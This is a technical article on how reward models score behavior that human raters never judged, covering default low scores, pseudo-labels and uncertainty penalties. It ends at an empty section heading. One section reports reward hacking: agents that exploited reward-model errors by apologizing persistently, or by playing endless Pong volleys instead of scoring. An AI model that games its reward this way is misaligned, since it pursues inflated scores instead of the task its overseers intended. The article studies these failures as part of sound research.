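# Treating Unlabeled Behavior as Bad in Reward Models

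## Reward models and the behavior nobody has rated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards for its actions. Programmers can write the scoring rule by hand for some tasks, but nobody knows how to write one for tasks such as cleaning a table or answering a question helpfully. For these tasks, engineers ask people to judge samples of the agent's behavior and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the judgments. During training, the reward model must score everything the agent does in place of people, who have judged only a small part of it.

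One way to handle behavior nobody has rated is to treat it as bad until there is evidence to the contrary. This default is used in robotics, in learning from fixed datasets, in training language models and in systems that learn from users' clicks. It can save a good deal of human labor, but it can also give low scores to good behavior that nobody looked at.

### Policies, trajectories and rewards

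The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it picks an action in each situation, or state. A trajectory is the record of states and actions that results when the agent follows its policy, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment, or clip. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

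where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Many tasks come in episodes: a game finishes, or a robot falls over. In the usual formalism the agent then enters a terminal state, where it stays and collects a reward of 0 forever. That zero sounds like bookkeeping, but a good deal hangs on it once a model supplies the other rewards.

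Language models fit the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the response is the action and the model is the policy, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Many methods simplify further and treat each prompt as a separate problem with one action and one reward.

### Fitting the model to human judgments

A reward model, written $\hat r(s,a)$, takes a state and an action and returns a number. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes it as playing the role that the environment plays in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that engineers train it on human preferences. For language models, they usually start with a pretrained language model and add a small output layer that produces a single score.

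Human judgments come in two common forms. With scalar ratings, a person gives a segment $\sigma$ a number $y$, and training adjusts the model to shrink the squared error

$$\Big(y - \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

averaged over the rated segments, as Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, set it out. If a rater gives a clip 7 and the model's scores for its steps add up to 4, the squared error is 9.

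With comparisons, a person sees two clips and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used clips of one to two seconds and turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums of predicted rewards over the two clips. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is

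$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Training then minimizes $-\log P$ of the choices people made. If the sums are 3 and 1, the model gives clip 1 an 88% chance of being chosen. A rater who chooses clip 1 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one who chooses clip 2 adds 2.13. In the second case, training pushes the two sums closer together or reverses their order.

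Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores in simulated robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in Atari games.

### Scores where there are no ratings

In those experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The robot tasks took about 700 human comparisons each and the Atari games about 5,500. Yet the learning algorithm needs a reward at every step, and the reward model, a neural network, returns a number for any input, whether or not it resembles the training data.

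Before training, a reward model's score for unrated behavior depends on the model's random initial weights. Muslimani and Taylor call such scores "random estimates" and note that only a teacher's feedback would ordinarily improve them. After training, the score is an extrapolation from rated behavior. Extrapolation can work very well. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. But neither loss function constrains scores far from the rated examples, so two models can fit every human judgment equally well and disagree completely about unrated behavior.

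Training moves the policy toward high-scoring responses, which makes random errors in the reward model more harmful than they would be if the policy sampled behavior at random. Suppose a thousand unrated responses are all equally good, and the reward model scores each with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring response is overrated by about 3.2 on average, compared with 0 for a response picked at random. Liu and colleagues make the general point that harm depends on the error in the options that optimization selects, and that average accuracy on the rated data reveals little about this error. As training proceeds, the policy may also come to favor outputs that were rare or absent among those people rated.

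*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy then apologized persistently to get the inflated reward, and training collapsed. Christiano and colleagues saw a related failure when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger reward model.

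One inaccurate score can also affect how training treats other responses to the same prompt. Some training methods reward each response by how far its score is above the group's average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". An unreliable response with an extreme score gets an advantage of +1.66, while a better response falls below the average and gets −0.15, so training discourages the better response.

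Engineers have partial remedies that don't involve rescoring unrated behavior. They can keep collecting judgments as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues recommend. They can also penalize the policy for diverging from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty limits how far the policy moves into unrated behavior, but it doesn't change the scores of that behavior.

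### Low, neutral, high, or the model's own guess

A designer can let the reward model extrapolate scores for unrated behavior, which takes no extra work and works well where that behavior resembles rated behavior. The designer can also override or adjust those scores. A neutral default gives unrated behavior roughly the average score of rated behavior. Unrated behavior then scores higher than anything raters placed below average, so a policy whose known options are poor will shift toward it. A high default pushes the policy toward unrated behavior in general, while a low default keeps it to what people have seen and liked.

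Giving unrated behavior a low reward makes sense mainly if most of that behavior is bad. Random motor commands rarely open a drawer, and a random string of words rarely answers a question, so a low reward is usually correct for them. It becomes less reliable as the policy improves, because more of the policy's unrated behavior is then good.

The effect of a wrong default depends largely on whether the agent can find out that it was wrong. In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts in its environment during training and learns from the results. In offline reinforcement learning, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, it must learn its policy from a fixed dataset without any new interaction. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the usual reasons for working offline: new data may be too expensive to collect, as in robotics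 or education, or trial and error may be unsafe, as in driving and medicine.

Pessimism means scoring an option by a low estimate of its value when data on it are scarce. It suits offline learning, where an agent that overestimates an untested action cannot discover the mistake before deployment. However, a pessimistic agent also passes over untested actions that would have worked.

Optimism means giving an option a high estimate when data are scarce, so that the agent tries it. Murphy describes the simplest version, in which the agent adds a bonus of $c/\sqrt{N}$ to the average reward of an action it has tried $N$ times, where $c$ is a constant. The bonus shrinks with each trial, so the agent soon stops favoring an overrated action. Optimistic labels for unrated behavior apply the same idea to a reward model.

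### Four ways in for a low default

The most direct way to treat unlabeled behavior as bad is to give it a fixed low reward. Muslimani and Taylor recorded 50,000 steps from an agent acting at random, labeled every step with the lowest reward the environment allows, and trained the reward model on these pseudo-labels before collecting any human feedback.

A designer can also use unlabeled behavior as the negative class of a classifier. A well-known example is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) builds on. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from the learner's, and rewards the learner for steps that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's. Nobody inspects the learner's steps before they are used as negatives.

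An uncertainty penalty makes the low default a matter of degree. The training program replaces $\hat r(x,y)$, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures how uncertain the score is and $\lambda > 0$ sets how much that uncertainty costs. Liu and colleagues class this as a pessimistic objective. Behavior close to the rated examples loses little, and behavior far from them can lose a lot, provided that $s$ really does rise where the model is ignorant.

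The last form treats a lack of response as disapproval. Murphy gives the example of an online advertising system that picks one ad for each page to maximize clicks. An ad that draws no click gets no reward, whether the user disliked it or never noticed it.

These forms differ in how easily evidence can override them. Later ratings can overwrite a label from pre-training, and an uncertainty penalty should shrink as data accumulate. Repeatedly giving a classifier the learner's newest behavior as negative examples reinforces the default throughout training. An item that a user didn't click stays labeled zero unless the user later clicks it.

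### Low relative to what

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference $R_1 - R_2$. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the total for each $k$-step clip by $ck$, so the difference and the predicted preference stay the same. Comparisons therefore cannot distinguish a model whose scores run from −1 to 0 from one with the same scores shifted to run from 0 to 1. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to average 0. Scalar ratings do fix the level, because each rating is an absolute value.

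For a comparison-trained model, a default score is low only if it is low relative to the scores of rated behavior. A label of 0 is low if rated clips score around 5 but high if they score around −5. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, only relative scores matter, because adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change the ranking. The same is true, without discounting, for tasks in which all episodes have equal length.

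Where an episode can end early, the level itself matters. Imagine a robot on a raised walkway, ten steps from a goal. People have scored the final step, onto the goal, at +5 and have rated nothing else. The robot can also step off the edge at once. Either event ends the episode, and from then on the reward is 0. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Default for each unrated step | Walk to the goal | Step off at once | Pace up and down for 100 steps |
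|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −1 | −100 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 14 | 1 | 100 |

With a default of −1, the best of these choices is to step off the edge, because the total penalty for nine unrated steps is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. With 0, the robot walks to the goal. With +1, it does better to avoid both endings for as long as it can. For a default $d$, the goal beats the edge only if $9d + 5 > d$, which means $d$ must be above −0.625. If the goal were 100 steps away, the threshold would be about −0.05, so over a long unrated stretch even a mildly negative default makes stepping off the edge the better choice.

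If the default stays at −1 and the goal step drops from +5 to +4, every step scores exactly 1 less than in the row with a default of 0. The two reward functions then predict the same answer to every comparison of equally long clips, so no number of such comparisons would be enough to determine which one the raters had in mind. Yet the function with a default of 0 still leads to the goal (5 against 0), while the other leads off the edge (−1 against −5).

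Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe the opposite case in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their grid world, each step toward a goal has a reward of −1. If that reward is shifted to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal. They report that this kind of comparison-based learning did catastrophically badly in such tasks unless they added a fix, whether the preferences were synthetic or came from real people.

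The problem is built into the negative-class form. Let $D$ be the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the common reward $\log D$ can never be positive, so every extra step lowers the total reward, while the alternative $-\log(1-D)$ can never be negative and rewards the agent for going in loops. A third version, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can take either sign. But early in training the classifier easily distinguishes the learner's steps from the expert's, so rewards skew negative and agents commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls ending early termination bias and looping survival bias, and traces both to the implicit reward of 0 at the terminal state.

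The fixes all deal with the implicit reward of zero after an episode ends. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, partly because an ending gives away information about the goal. In the robot tasks they replaced early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn. Kostrikov and colleagues let the classifier score the terminal state too, so that ending an episode earns a good score only if the expert's episodes also ended. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that this can still fail when a task has several endings and only some of them count as success. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) instead change the comparisons between clips, by including steps after the end of an episode with their reward held at 0. Adding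 a constant $c$ to the reward for every other step then adds $cm$ to the total for a clip that ends after $m$ of its $k$ steps and $ck$ to the total for a full clip, so comparing the two gives information about the level of the reward.

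## Pre-training a reward model on random behavior labeled as worst

*Data Driven Reward Initialization For Preference Based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) proposes using data to set a reward model's initial scores, to reduce the effect of its random starting weights without extra work for the human rater. Muslimani and Taylor's method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), also sets initial scores from data, by giving pseudo-labels to random behavior. SDP is about the simplest way to give behavior a low score by default, and they tested it with both human and simulated raters.

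### From random motion to the first comparison

SDP starts with a set of transitions, each consisting of a state and the action the agent took there. Ideally, every transition would have a true reward within some small $\epsilon$ of the minimum, $r_{\min}$. Nobody can check this, because the true reward is unknown. Muslimani and Taylor therefore assume that their 50,000 random transitions are all poor and label them with $r_{\min}$, which is 0 in their experiments.

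Next, they fit the reward model to these labels. With a minimum of 0, the squared-error loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r(s_i,a_i)^2,$$

so pre-training shrinks the model's output toward zero on the states and actions that random motion produces. It puts no direct constraint on the output anywhere else. During pre-training the network ends in a tanh function, which can return any value between −1 and 1, so unfamiliar behavior may score above the random data or below it. SDP therefore gives a low score to a particular stock of recorded behavior, and leaves the scores of behavior that the agent hasn't yet produced to extrapolation.

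The program then copies the labeled transitions into the agent's replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the agent learns. The agent acts in its environment (for 20,000 steps in the locomotion tasks) and updates its policy. Random motion now scores about 0, and this pushes the agent toward behavior that scores higher. In a door-opening task, Muslimani and Taylor found that the agent visited a different distribution of states after this phase.

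A person begins rating clips only at this stage. The program draws the clips from a separate pool that was empty until the agent began this new phase, so it never asks about the original random data. From this point, training follows an ordinary feedback algorithm. The reward model's new training set excludes the pseudo-labels. They affect the model only through its pre-trained weights, which human judgments can change. Each time the reward model changes, the program recomputes the rewards in the replay buffer, including those that started as zeros.

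### Results with simulated raters

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four algorithms that learn from comparisons. PEBBLE (2021) has the agent explore widely without any reward before feedback begins. The other three build on PEBBLE. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward model label some unrated clips itself. RUNE adds a bonus for behavior whose score is uncertain, and MRN adjusts the reward model partly according to how well the agent's value estimates predict the preferences.

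The nine tasks use simulated robots. Four come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns range from 0 to 1,000, and five are manipulation tasks from Meta-World, measured by success rate. A program with access to the true reward answered the comparisons. Each algorithm got the same number of answers with SDP as without it, and the baselines also received the random data, so extra experience alone can't explain SDP's advantage. The table gives the average final performance of PEBBLE over five training runs.

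| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42% | 80% |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38% | 80% |
| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Window-open | 200 | 34% | 54% |

In 23 of 36 comparisons across the four algorithms, SDP significantly improved either final performance or the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns sooner. It never made either measure significantly worse. All four algorithms improved on Cartpole-swingup, Walker-walk and Hammer, but only one of the four did on Cheetah-run, Door-lock and Window-open.

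The reported p-values are consistent with one-sided tests, which test only for improvement. With two-sided tests at the same 5% level, 20 of the 23 improvements would still be significant. Two of the p-values for Door-unlock also seem to be swapped, since a rise from 26% to 36% has p = 0.02 while a rise from 20% to 80% has p = 0.354. Swapping them back would leave the number of significant improvements at 23.

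There is stronger evidence that SDP often helps than that it never hurts. When Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to RUNE, for instance, success on Door-lock fell from 62% to 40%. Five runs per condition are too few to tell whether the drop was due to chance.

SDP also worked with scalar ratings, which share a scale with the pseudo-labels. On Walker-walk it scored 931, against 363 for a version of PEBBLE that learns from ratings. The scores were 863 and 522 on Cheetah-run, and 777 and 544 on Quadruped-walk. With as few as 60 ratings, SDP's final performance was about as good as that of an agent trained on the true reward.

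In three further experiments, Muslimani and Taylor took the unlabeled data from partly trained agents instead of random motion. These agents were working on a related task with the same robot, such as standing instead of walking, and scored about 15–20% as high as fully trained agents on their own task. SDP did about as well with these data as with data from the target task.

### Sixteen human raters

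Unlike people, a simulated rater applies the true reward perfectly every time. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models, and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the studies' own authors.

The SDP study had 16 participants and two tasks in which the agent must swing up a pole and balance it. Seven people gave 40 comparisons each on Pendulum-swingup, twelve gave 48 each on Cartpole-swingup, and three people did both. Participants read the goal and some advice on which behavior to prefer, then watched pairs of clips about two seconds long. In both tasks, SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on final performance or on the area under the learning curve. On Cartpole-swingup, SDP performed about as well with human raters as with the simulated one.

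According to the paper's description, each participant gave preferences for one run of SDP and one of PEBBLE. This is a within-subjects design, although the paper calls it between-subjects, which would mean that different people rated each algorithm. One advantage of a within-subjects design is that a careless rater affects both algorithms. But practice or fatigue could favor one of them, and the paper doesn't report the order in which people rated them.

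Twelve of the sixteen participants had a background in AI or machine learning, and everyone judging a given task received the same advice on how to judge it. This advice applied even to poor attempts, where participants were to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher. The study is therefore good evidence that SDP tolerates ordinary human error, but it provides little evidence about raters who disagree about the goal. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by gender, age or education, but with only 7 raters on one task and 12 on the other, they could have detected only very large differences.

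### What the pseudo-labels contribute

Every pseudo-label in SDP is the same number, so pre-training only teaches the reward model to output zero. Muslimani and Taylor replaced the transitions used in pre-training with 50,000 invented ones, drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution. The agent still had the real random data in its replay buffer. Final performance was significantly lower than with real transitions, which suggests that it matters which transitions the model learns to output zero for.

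They also tried skipping pre-training and setting all the network's weights and biases to zero, so it output zero for every input. Performance dropped sharply. This test is less informative than it looks, because such a network can hardly learn. Its hidden units all output zero, so the last layer's weights receive no gradient, and because those weights are zero, no gradient reaches the earlier layers. Only the final bias can change, and changing it raises or lowers every score equally. A fairer test would set only the last layer to zero. The output would still start at zero, but the network could learn normally.

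Using only one of SDP's two phases also gave worse results than using both. With pre-training alone, the agent's behavior doesn't change early on, so the first questions to the rater are less useful. Skipping pre-training leaves the reward model with its random initial scores.

Muslimani and Taylor also tried a simpler procedure from offline reinforcement learning. They put the random transitions into the replay buffer with a reward of 0 and did not pre-train the reward model. With PEBBLE on Walker-walk, this reached an average return of 104, no better than PEBBLE alone and far below the 490 of full SDP.

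On Walker-walk, pre-training on 5,000 random transitions gave the worst results, while 15,000 and 50,000 did comparably or better. SDP kept its advantage over the ratings version of PEBBLE with 60, 100 and 200 ratings.

Muslimani and Taylor ran two more experiments on wrong labels. In the first, they froze the zeros in the replay buffer instead of recomputing them as the reward model improved, and performance suffered. Some random steps are better than others, but the agent can't learn this from labels that stay at zero, however much the reward model has learned. In the second, they labeled transitions from a fully trained Cheetah-run agent as zero, and SDP failed. The reward model started out giving the lowest score to the behavior the rater would want, and the available feedback wasn't enough to correct this.

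SDP can therefore correct some false negatives but not a dataset full of them. The experiments don't show at what point the labels start to do more harm than good. The partly trained agents had learned a related task, and their scores on it don't show how good their behavior was for the target task.

### How far the benchmarks favor the assumption

In the locomotion tasks the true reward for a step lies between 0 and 1, so a label of 0 is wrong by the amount of reward the step earned. The published version of the paper by Muslimani and Taylor shows the rewards that a random policy earned in three of these tasks. No step on Cheetah-run earned more than 0.007, so the label is almost exactly right there. Rewards reached about 0.29 on Walker-walk and 0.9997 on Quadruped-walk, so at least one random step on Quadruped-walk was nearly as good as possible.

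Muslimani and Taylor conclude that the zeros should introduce little reward bias. This is clearly true for Cheetah-run and less clearly true for Quadruped-walk. Yet three of the four comparison-based algorithms improved significantly on Quadruped-walk and only one did on Cheetah-run, so accurate labels evidently aren't enough to produce a large gain. One likely reason for the difference is that the baselines on Cheetah-run had less room to improve. They scored between 583 and 728 without SDP, while PEBBLE, RUNE and MRN scored between 200 and 364 on Quadruped-walk.

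The benchmarks make SDP's assumption easy to satisfy in other ways. Random motion in a simulator takes little effort to generate and breaks nothing, so a designer can produce as much poor behavior as the method needs. The environment has a known minimum reward. Episodes have a fixed length, so an agent can't avoid more low scores by ending the episode early.

Unlabeled data from outside a simulator often don't come from random behavior. If a company has a year of unrated logs from working robots, much of the behavior in them is probably competent, since the robots were doing their jobs. Labeling it all as worst would be closer to the experiment with the fully trained agent than to the one with random motion. A designer could still use SDP by collecting deliberately poor behavior, but this would take time and wear down the robot, and the logs would still need some other treatment.

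### Ranking behavior by how much noise it contains

Random behavior served as a low point before SDP. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) used it to learn a reward model from demonstrations, without human ratings. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then runs that policy with varying amounts of noise. With probability $\epsilon$ the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the one the policy recommends. D-REX assumes that a run with less noise is better than one with more.

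For Atari games, Brown and colleagues used five noise levels, from 0.02 to 1, with 20 runs at each. Each pair of runs from different levels is a comparison, so the 100 runs give 4,000 comparisons without any human answers. They fit a reward model to these with the same kind of formula that others use for human choices. A feature that becomes rarer as noise increases is probably desirable, and one that is equally common at every level probably doesn't matter. SDP's pseudo-labels can't show this, because they make no distinctions within the random data.

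Agents trained on the resulting reward models did better than the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, counting the best of three training runs. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the average return was 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. The exception was Pong, where D-REX averaged −9.5 and the demonstrator 3.7. These results are important because they show that a reward model trained only on mediocre and worse behavior can sometimes extrapolate to behavior better than anything in its training data.

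Brown and colleagues tested their central assumption, that more noise makes behavior worse, by measuring performance at different noise levels. They found that performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that this may not hold in more complex domains. A noisier run could be better if, say, a copied policy gets a robot stuck against a wall and a few random actions free it. SDP makes the weaker assumption that random behavior is poor, and assumes nothing about the order of behavior in between.

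### Letting the reward model supply the labels

SURF, one of the algorithms to which Muslimani and Taylor added SDP, labels unrated behavior using the reward model's own predictions rather than a fixed assumption. After people have answered some comparisons, the reward model predicts which of two unrated clips they would prefer. If the predicted probability is above a threshold $\tau$, SURF trains on the prediction as if it were a human answer. Otherwise it ignores the pair. Park and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two clips' total predicted rewards must differ by at least 4.6 for a probability of 0.99, and by at least 6.9 for 0.999.

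With such a high threshold, each pseudo-label has only a small effect. A pair that just passes at 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, compared with 0.69 for a pair at 0.5. SURF partly compensates by drawing four unlabeled pairs for every labeled one. It also cuts slightly shorter pieces from the clips, on the assumption that small changes in timing would rarely change a person's preference.

On Window Open, a Meta-World task, SURF with 400 comparisons matched an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500 to come close. On Walker-walk, pseudo-labels and shorter clips each improved PEBBLE, and combining them worked best. The gain was larger with 50 or 100 comparisons than with 400. Performance dropped when Park and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold for pseudo-labels to 0.95.

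SURF's pseudo-labels can mark behavior as good, which SDP's labels never do, but they depend on what the reward model has already learned from people. If the model is confidently wrong about some behavior, training on its own predictions will reinforce the error. SURF also can't help before the first human answers arrive, which is when SDP pre-trains the reward model.

The methods are therefore easy to combine. In Muslimani and Taylor's experiments, SURF alone scored 202 on Walker-walk with 100 comparisons, only slightly above PEBBLE's 174, and adding SDP raised the score to 436. Park and colleagues had reported a clearer improvement from SURF over PEBBLE on the same task with the same number of comparisons. The setups differed in at least one relevant way. Park's group asked about clips on which several reward models disagreed, while Muslimani and Taylor chose clips at random.

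More recent pseudo-labels can be very accurate, but not on every task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a handful of labeled comparisons to generate labels for other pairs. These labels matched the true preference 90% to 99% of the time on three locomotion datasets and 93% to 97% of the time on three manipulation tasks, but only 67% of the time on a fourth manipulation task, Sweep-into.

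### The opposite assumption

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people would prefer a trajectory they haven't rated. Let $R(\tau)$ be the list of predicted rewards along an unlabeled trajectory $\tau$. From a comparison that someone has answered, take the preferred trajectory $\tau_g$ and the rejected one $\tau_b$. The "triplet loss" is

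$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert R(\tau)-R(\tau_g)\rVert^2-\lVert R(\tau)-R(\tau_b)\rVert+m\big),$$

where $m$ is a margin that the designer chooses. Minimizing it brings the unlabeled trajectory's rewards closer to those of the preferred one and moves them away from those of the rejected one.

Suppose each trajectory has one step, the preferred one has a reward of 1, the rejected one has a reward of 0, and the margin is 0.5. An unlabeled trajectory with a reward of 0.5 then has a loss of 0.25. If the other two rewards stay fixed, training raises the unlabeled trajectory's reward to about 0.63, where the loss becomes zero. SDP would have started that reward at 0.

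Verma and colleagues combined this loss with another that makes the reward model's internal representation reflect how many actions it takes to get from one state to another. On Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE reached a return of about 400, while the combined method came close to the 980 of an agent trained on the true reward. On Sweep-Into, the combined method succeeded almost every time, compared with about 75% for SURF, a figure they took from the SURF paper rather than rerunning the method. Each of the two losses also beat PEBBLE on its own.

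Labeling unrated behavior as worst and treating it as preferred can both help, even though the assumptions are opposite. The main difference is in the data. SDP applies its pseudo-labels to random motion, while the triplet loss uses trajectories from the agent's replay buffer, which contains more good behavior as training goes on. Both methods also expose the reward model to many real states that it would otherwise never see in training, which may account for part of the benefit. The labels still matter, since SDP failed with the fully trained agent's data. The evidence for treating unrated behavior as preferred is thinner and comes from two tasks with simulated raters.

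Other recent work on feedback efficiency relies less on fixed assumptions about unrated behavior. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of clips that people can easily tell apart and steers exploration toward behavior they have preferred, with promising results in six simulated tasks and four on real robots. *Preference VLM* (2025) gets additional labels from a vision-language model. In its Meta-World experiments, an early phase used 250 human comparisons to train both the vision-language model and the reward model, and the total budget was 30,000 labels, including those from people and the vision-language model. Unlike a fixed low label, the vision-language model's labels can distinguish a good attempt from poor ones, provided they are accurate for the task.

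## Lowering reward where the model is uncertain

A fixed low reward treats all unlabeled behavior alike, even behavior that closely resembles something people have rated highly. Unlabeled Data Sharing (UDS), for example, gives a reward of 0 to every unlabeled transition in an offline dataset. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposes Provable Data Sharing (PDS), which uses the labeled data to predict a reward for each unlabeled transition, then lowers the prediction by more when those data provide less information about similar transitions.

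### How PDS scores a transition

PDS starts with a small offline dataset that includes rewards and a second, usually larger, dataset that doesn't. It describes each state and action by a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features. Ridge regression estimates the weights $\hat\theta$ from the labeled data. It minimizes the squared prediction error plus $\nu$ times the squared size of the weights, which holds the weights near zero until there are enough data to move them. PDS then gives each transition the reward

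$$\tilde r(s,a)=\max\Big\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta-\alpha\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\ 0\Big\},\qquad \Lambda=\nu I+\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

The first term is the predicted reward, and the square root measures its uncertainty. The matrix $\Lambda$ adds up information from the $N_0$ labeled transitions, so the uncertainty is small for feature combinations that are common among them and large for rare ones. The penalty weight $\alpha$ sets how much uncertainty lowers the reward. Clipping the result at 0 is safe if true rewards are never negative, and it rules out the negative default rewards that made stepping off the raised walkway worthwhile.

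Suppose each action has its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for all others, and both $\nu$ and $\alpha$ are 1. If an action has $n$ labels averaging 0.8, its predicted reward is $0.8n/(n+1)$ and its uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$.

| Labels | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
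| 99 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

With one or two labels, the pessimistic reward is still 0. An action with 99 labels and an average of 0.3 gets about 0.20, so it ranks above the better action, which has three labels.

With no labels, the regression sets every weight to 0 and predicts a reward of 0 for everything. Subtracting the penalty makes this negative, and clipping brings it back to 0. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that their version of PDS also reduces to UDS when labels are scarce or the unlabeled data differ greatly from the labeled data. Their version replaces the fixed list of features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. A transition then gets a substantial reward only if it resembles labeled transitions that did well.

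So PDS starts from the same point as UDS but moves away from it as labels arrive. Both methods need some labels, because if every reward in the data is 0, all policies look equally good.

### What the guarantee assumes

With a large enough $\alpha$, there is a high probability that every true reward lies within one penalty of its prediction. Subtracting the penalty then gives a reward that is never too high, and too low by at most twice the penalty. Hu and colleagues use this to limit how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

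$$\text{shortfall}\ \le\ \frac{A}{\sqrt{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}+\frac{B}{\sqrt{N_0C_0}}.$$

Here $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled transitions, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each dataset covers what an optimal policy would do. $A$ and $B$ depend on the number of features, the discount factor and the range of rewards, and only logarithmically on the amount of data.

Unlabeled data reduce the first term but not the second, because they show how the environment responds to actions but not which outcomes people want. Even with unlimited unlabeled data, halving the second term takes about four times as many labels. UDS causes a different kind of error by giving unlabeled transitions a reward of zero. If these transitions make up 90% of the data and their true reward averages 0.5, the average error over the whole dataset is 0.45, and collecting more data in the same proportion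 doesn't reduce it.

The guarantee assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in features the designer already knows. It also requires that the labeled data and the unlabeled data each cover every combination of features that an optimal policy relies on. If the labeled data leave out an essential part of the task, $C_0$ is 0 and the bound is vacuous. Lai and colleagues drop the linearity assumption, but their explicit learning rates require coverage of the whole feature space. They show that such coverage is impossible for kernels with infinitely many features, including the one in their own experiments.

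A penalty large enough for the proof to hold may also be too large to be useful. For ten actions with 99 labels each, rewards of at most 1 and a confidence level of 95%, Hu and colleagues' formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 8.2, rather than the 1 in the table above. The penalty is then 0.82, so an action with an average reward of 0.8 still gets 0 after 99 labels.

For their robot experiments, Hu and colleagues therefore used a practical version that the theorem doesn't cover. They trained ten neural networks to predict reward, took the lowest of the ten predictions, subtracted $k$ times their standard deviation and clipped the result at 0. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the lowest is already about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on average. $k$ rises when the networks predict less reward for the unlabeled data than for the labeled data. For instance, if the average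 prediction is 0.8 for unlabeled data and 1 for labeled data, $k$ is 5.

### PDS on recorded robot data

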